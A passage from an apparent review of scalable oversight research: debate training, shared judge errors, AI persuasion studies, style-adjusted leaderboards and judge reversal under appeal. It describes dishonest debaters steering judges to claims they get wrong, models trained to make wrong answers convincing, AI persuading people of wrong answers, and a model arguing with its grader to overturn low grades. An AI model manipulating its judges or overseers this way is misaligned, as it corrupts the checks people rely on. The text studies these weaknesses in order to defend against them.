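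The answers improved even though the verdicts got worse. This is possible because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so only differences between their rewards matter. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, it rejects 90% of the correct solutions, but a correct one still earns more on average. This works only if the developers want the solutions and ignore the verdicts. Wells and colleagues used a single training run for each method and had put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison, so they treat the result as promising but preliminary.

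It isn't clear that the critic has to be trained. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, selected the best of many attempts instead of training, and found that improving both the proposer and the critic was no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found fixed critics no better than no critic. The first result comes from selection and the second from preliminary training runs, so the methods may explain the difference. Both teams found that more rounds of debate can help when the judge is easy to exploit.

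### Errors that several judges share

A debate can break a large question into narrow claims and let the debaters choose which one the judge decides. This makes the judge's rare errors more dangerous, and high average accuracy offers little protection, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument to a claim the judge gets wrong. If a judge is wrong about a random 1% of narrow claims, and the debater can steer the argument to any of 200, there is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

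Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges each err on an independently chosen 1% of claims, a majority errs on only about 0.03%. The chance that the majority errs on at least one of the 200 claims is then about 6%, but it is still 87% if all three judges err on the same claims.

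Human jurors can share errors too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the ways people could introduce systematic error into training. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats such errors as a weakness of debate and looks for protocols that would partly avoid them.

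In Zhou's experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three judges accepted it. After training had made a model's wrong answers more convincing, the panel accepted 55% of them, up from 44% before training. Shared errors explain only part of this. Individually, the judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the trained model's wrong answers, so all three would have accepted about 47% even if their errors had been independent. Drawing judges from different model families offers little protection when each judge is this easy to convince.

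Carro and colleagues found that larger juries of similar models did no better. But their debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims the jury would get wrong, so the experiments don't settle how well a jury would resist a debater who could.

### How well models persuade people

People could serve as a check on model judges because they may not share a model's blind spots, but models can persuade people too. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions, some alone and some while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, and argued for the correct answer on about half the questions. The quiz takers also earned money for correct answers. The table shows how often they chose the persuader's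 answer.

| Persuader's answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid person |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| **Wrong** | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's advantage over the human in persuading people was about three times as large for wrong answers as for correct ones, partly because people already accepted most of the correct ones. The advantages are closer when measured by odds. Claude's odds of persuading people were roughly 1.4 times the human's for correct answers and 1.5 times for wrong ones. The practical effect is still worrying, because if half the advice is wrong, people would answer 71% of questions correctly with Claude and 75% with the less persuasive human.

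The researchers' analysis of the conversations suggests that Claude persuaded people by expressing more conviction than the human persuaders did. They also describe its language as more sophisticated. Both features are close to eloquence, but the study didn't vary them separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, which the researchers attribute to people noticing that it was unreliable. Most judge models lack this protection because they don't learn whether earlier advice was right. The experiment used a model from 2024 and doesn't show whether training on human approval made it so persuasive.

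### Rankings that adjust for style

Leaderboards rank models by how often people or judge models prefer their answers. Many use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *s*. If *p* is the probability that the first model's answer beats the second's, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*₁ − *s*₂.

If voters like long answers, a model can gain strength by writing at length. To correct for this, a leaderboard can add terms for style:

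ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*₁ − *s*₂ + *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each *γ* measures how much that feature helps an answer win, whichever model wrote it. The leaderboard estimates the strengths and style effects together, then ranks the models by strength alone.

For example, suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time, a difference of 0.20 in log-odds. If A's answers are longer by one unit of *x* and each unit adds 0.25 to the log-odds, A's adjusted strength is 0.05 lower than B's, so A ranks lower even though it wins more often.

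Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, introduced such an adjustment in August 2024 for the length of an answer and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it contained. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude tied for first place on difficult prompts.

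AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model instead of voters, adopted a similar correction for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking the same GPT-4 model for shorter or longer answers. The model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely.

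The main objection to adjusting for style is that style can be part of quality. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one omits. Warnings and padding both add words, so the regression adjusts for them in the same way. If better models write longer answers because those answers contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some of their real advantage. It also doesn't correct for features that nobody measures, such as a confident tone.

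A leaderboard could avoid the first problem by estimating style effects from pairs of answers that have the same content but different styles, then using those estimates to adjust the ordinary votes. It would have to repeat this for each new judge, since several judge models from 2026 give padded answers lower scores, while an older one gave them higher scores. Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings is a reasonable compromise, because some users want the answers that people prefer and others want to know how much of that preference depends on presentation.

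### When the losing side objects

Rankings also depend on each verdict being final, but someone can ask a judge model to reconsider. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 100 pairs of answers. When the judges saw the same pair again, 2 of 200 verdicts changed. After a neutral request to reconsider, none changed. But when given an argument for the answer they had rejected, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts.

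If the losing side always objected, the judges' agreement with human preferences would fall from about 68% to about 55%. The judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that had matched human preferences and corrected 54% of those that hadn't. Appeals to the opinion of outside experts were the most effective, reversing 74% of verdicts. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts where the two judges had disagreed at first, compared with 43% where they had agreed. The judges' stated confidence was uninformative, as it was always at least 70 out of 100.

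A second experiment makes the 49% harder to interpret. Its message favoured one of the two answers, whichever one the judge had chosen, and 19.4% of verdicts changed. The judges chose the favoured answer 49.4% of the time after this challenge, compared with 51.3% after a neutral message. If they had been following the arguments, the challenge should have raised that share. These figures imply that a message supporting the judge's verdict reversed it about as often as a message opposing it, roughly one time in five.

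The judges may therefore have been reacting more to being questioned than to the argument. Some messages expressed doubt about the verdict or reported that experts disagreed, which could sound like an objection whichever answer the message went on to support. Because the two experiments gave such different results, 49% is also a poor estimate of how often judges in general would give way, especially as both judges are old models from the same family.

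Six of the eight entries changed rank in the first experiment, while the overall order of the six systems stayed the same in the second. The first experiment is closer to a real appeal, because the winning side has no reason to object. It is also closer to training if a model could argue with its grader, because the model would gain only from overturning low grades.

Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a substantive error before it changes a verdict. In the deposit dispute, the arbitrator would reopen the case if the landlord pointed to a line on the signed list that the first decision had misread, but not if he only repeated that an expert agreed with him. A new judge could also hear the objection without seeing the first verdict, which would remove the pressure to back down. It would still have to decide whether the landlord had found an error or had only written a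 more persuasive letter.
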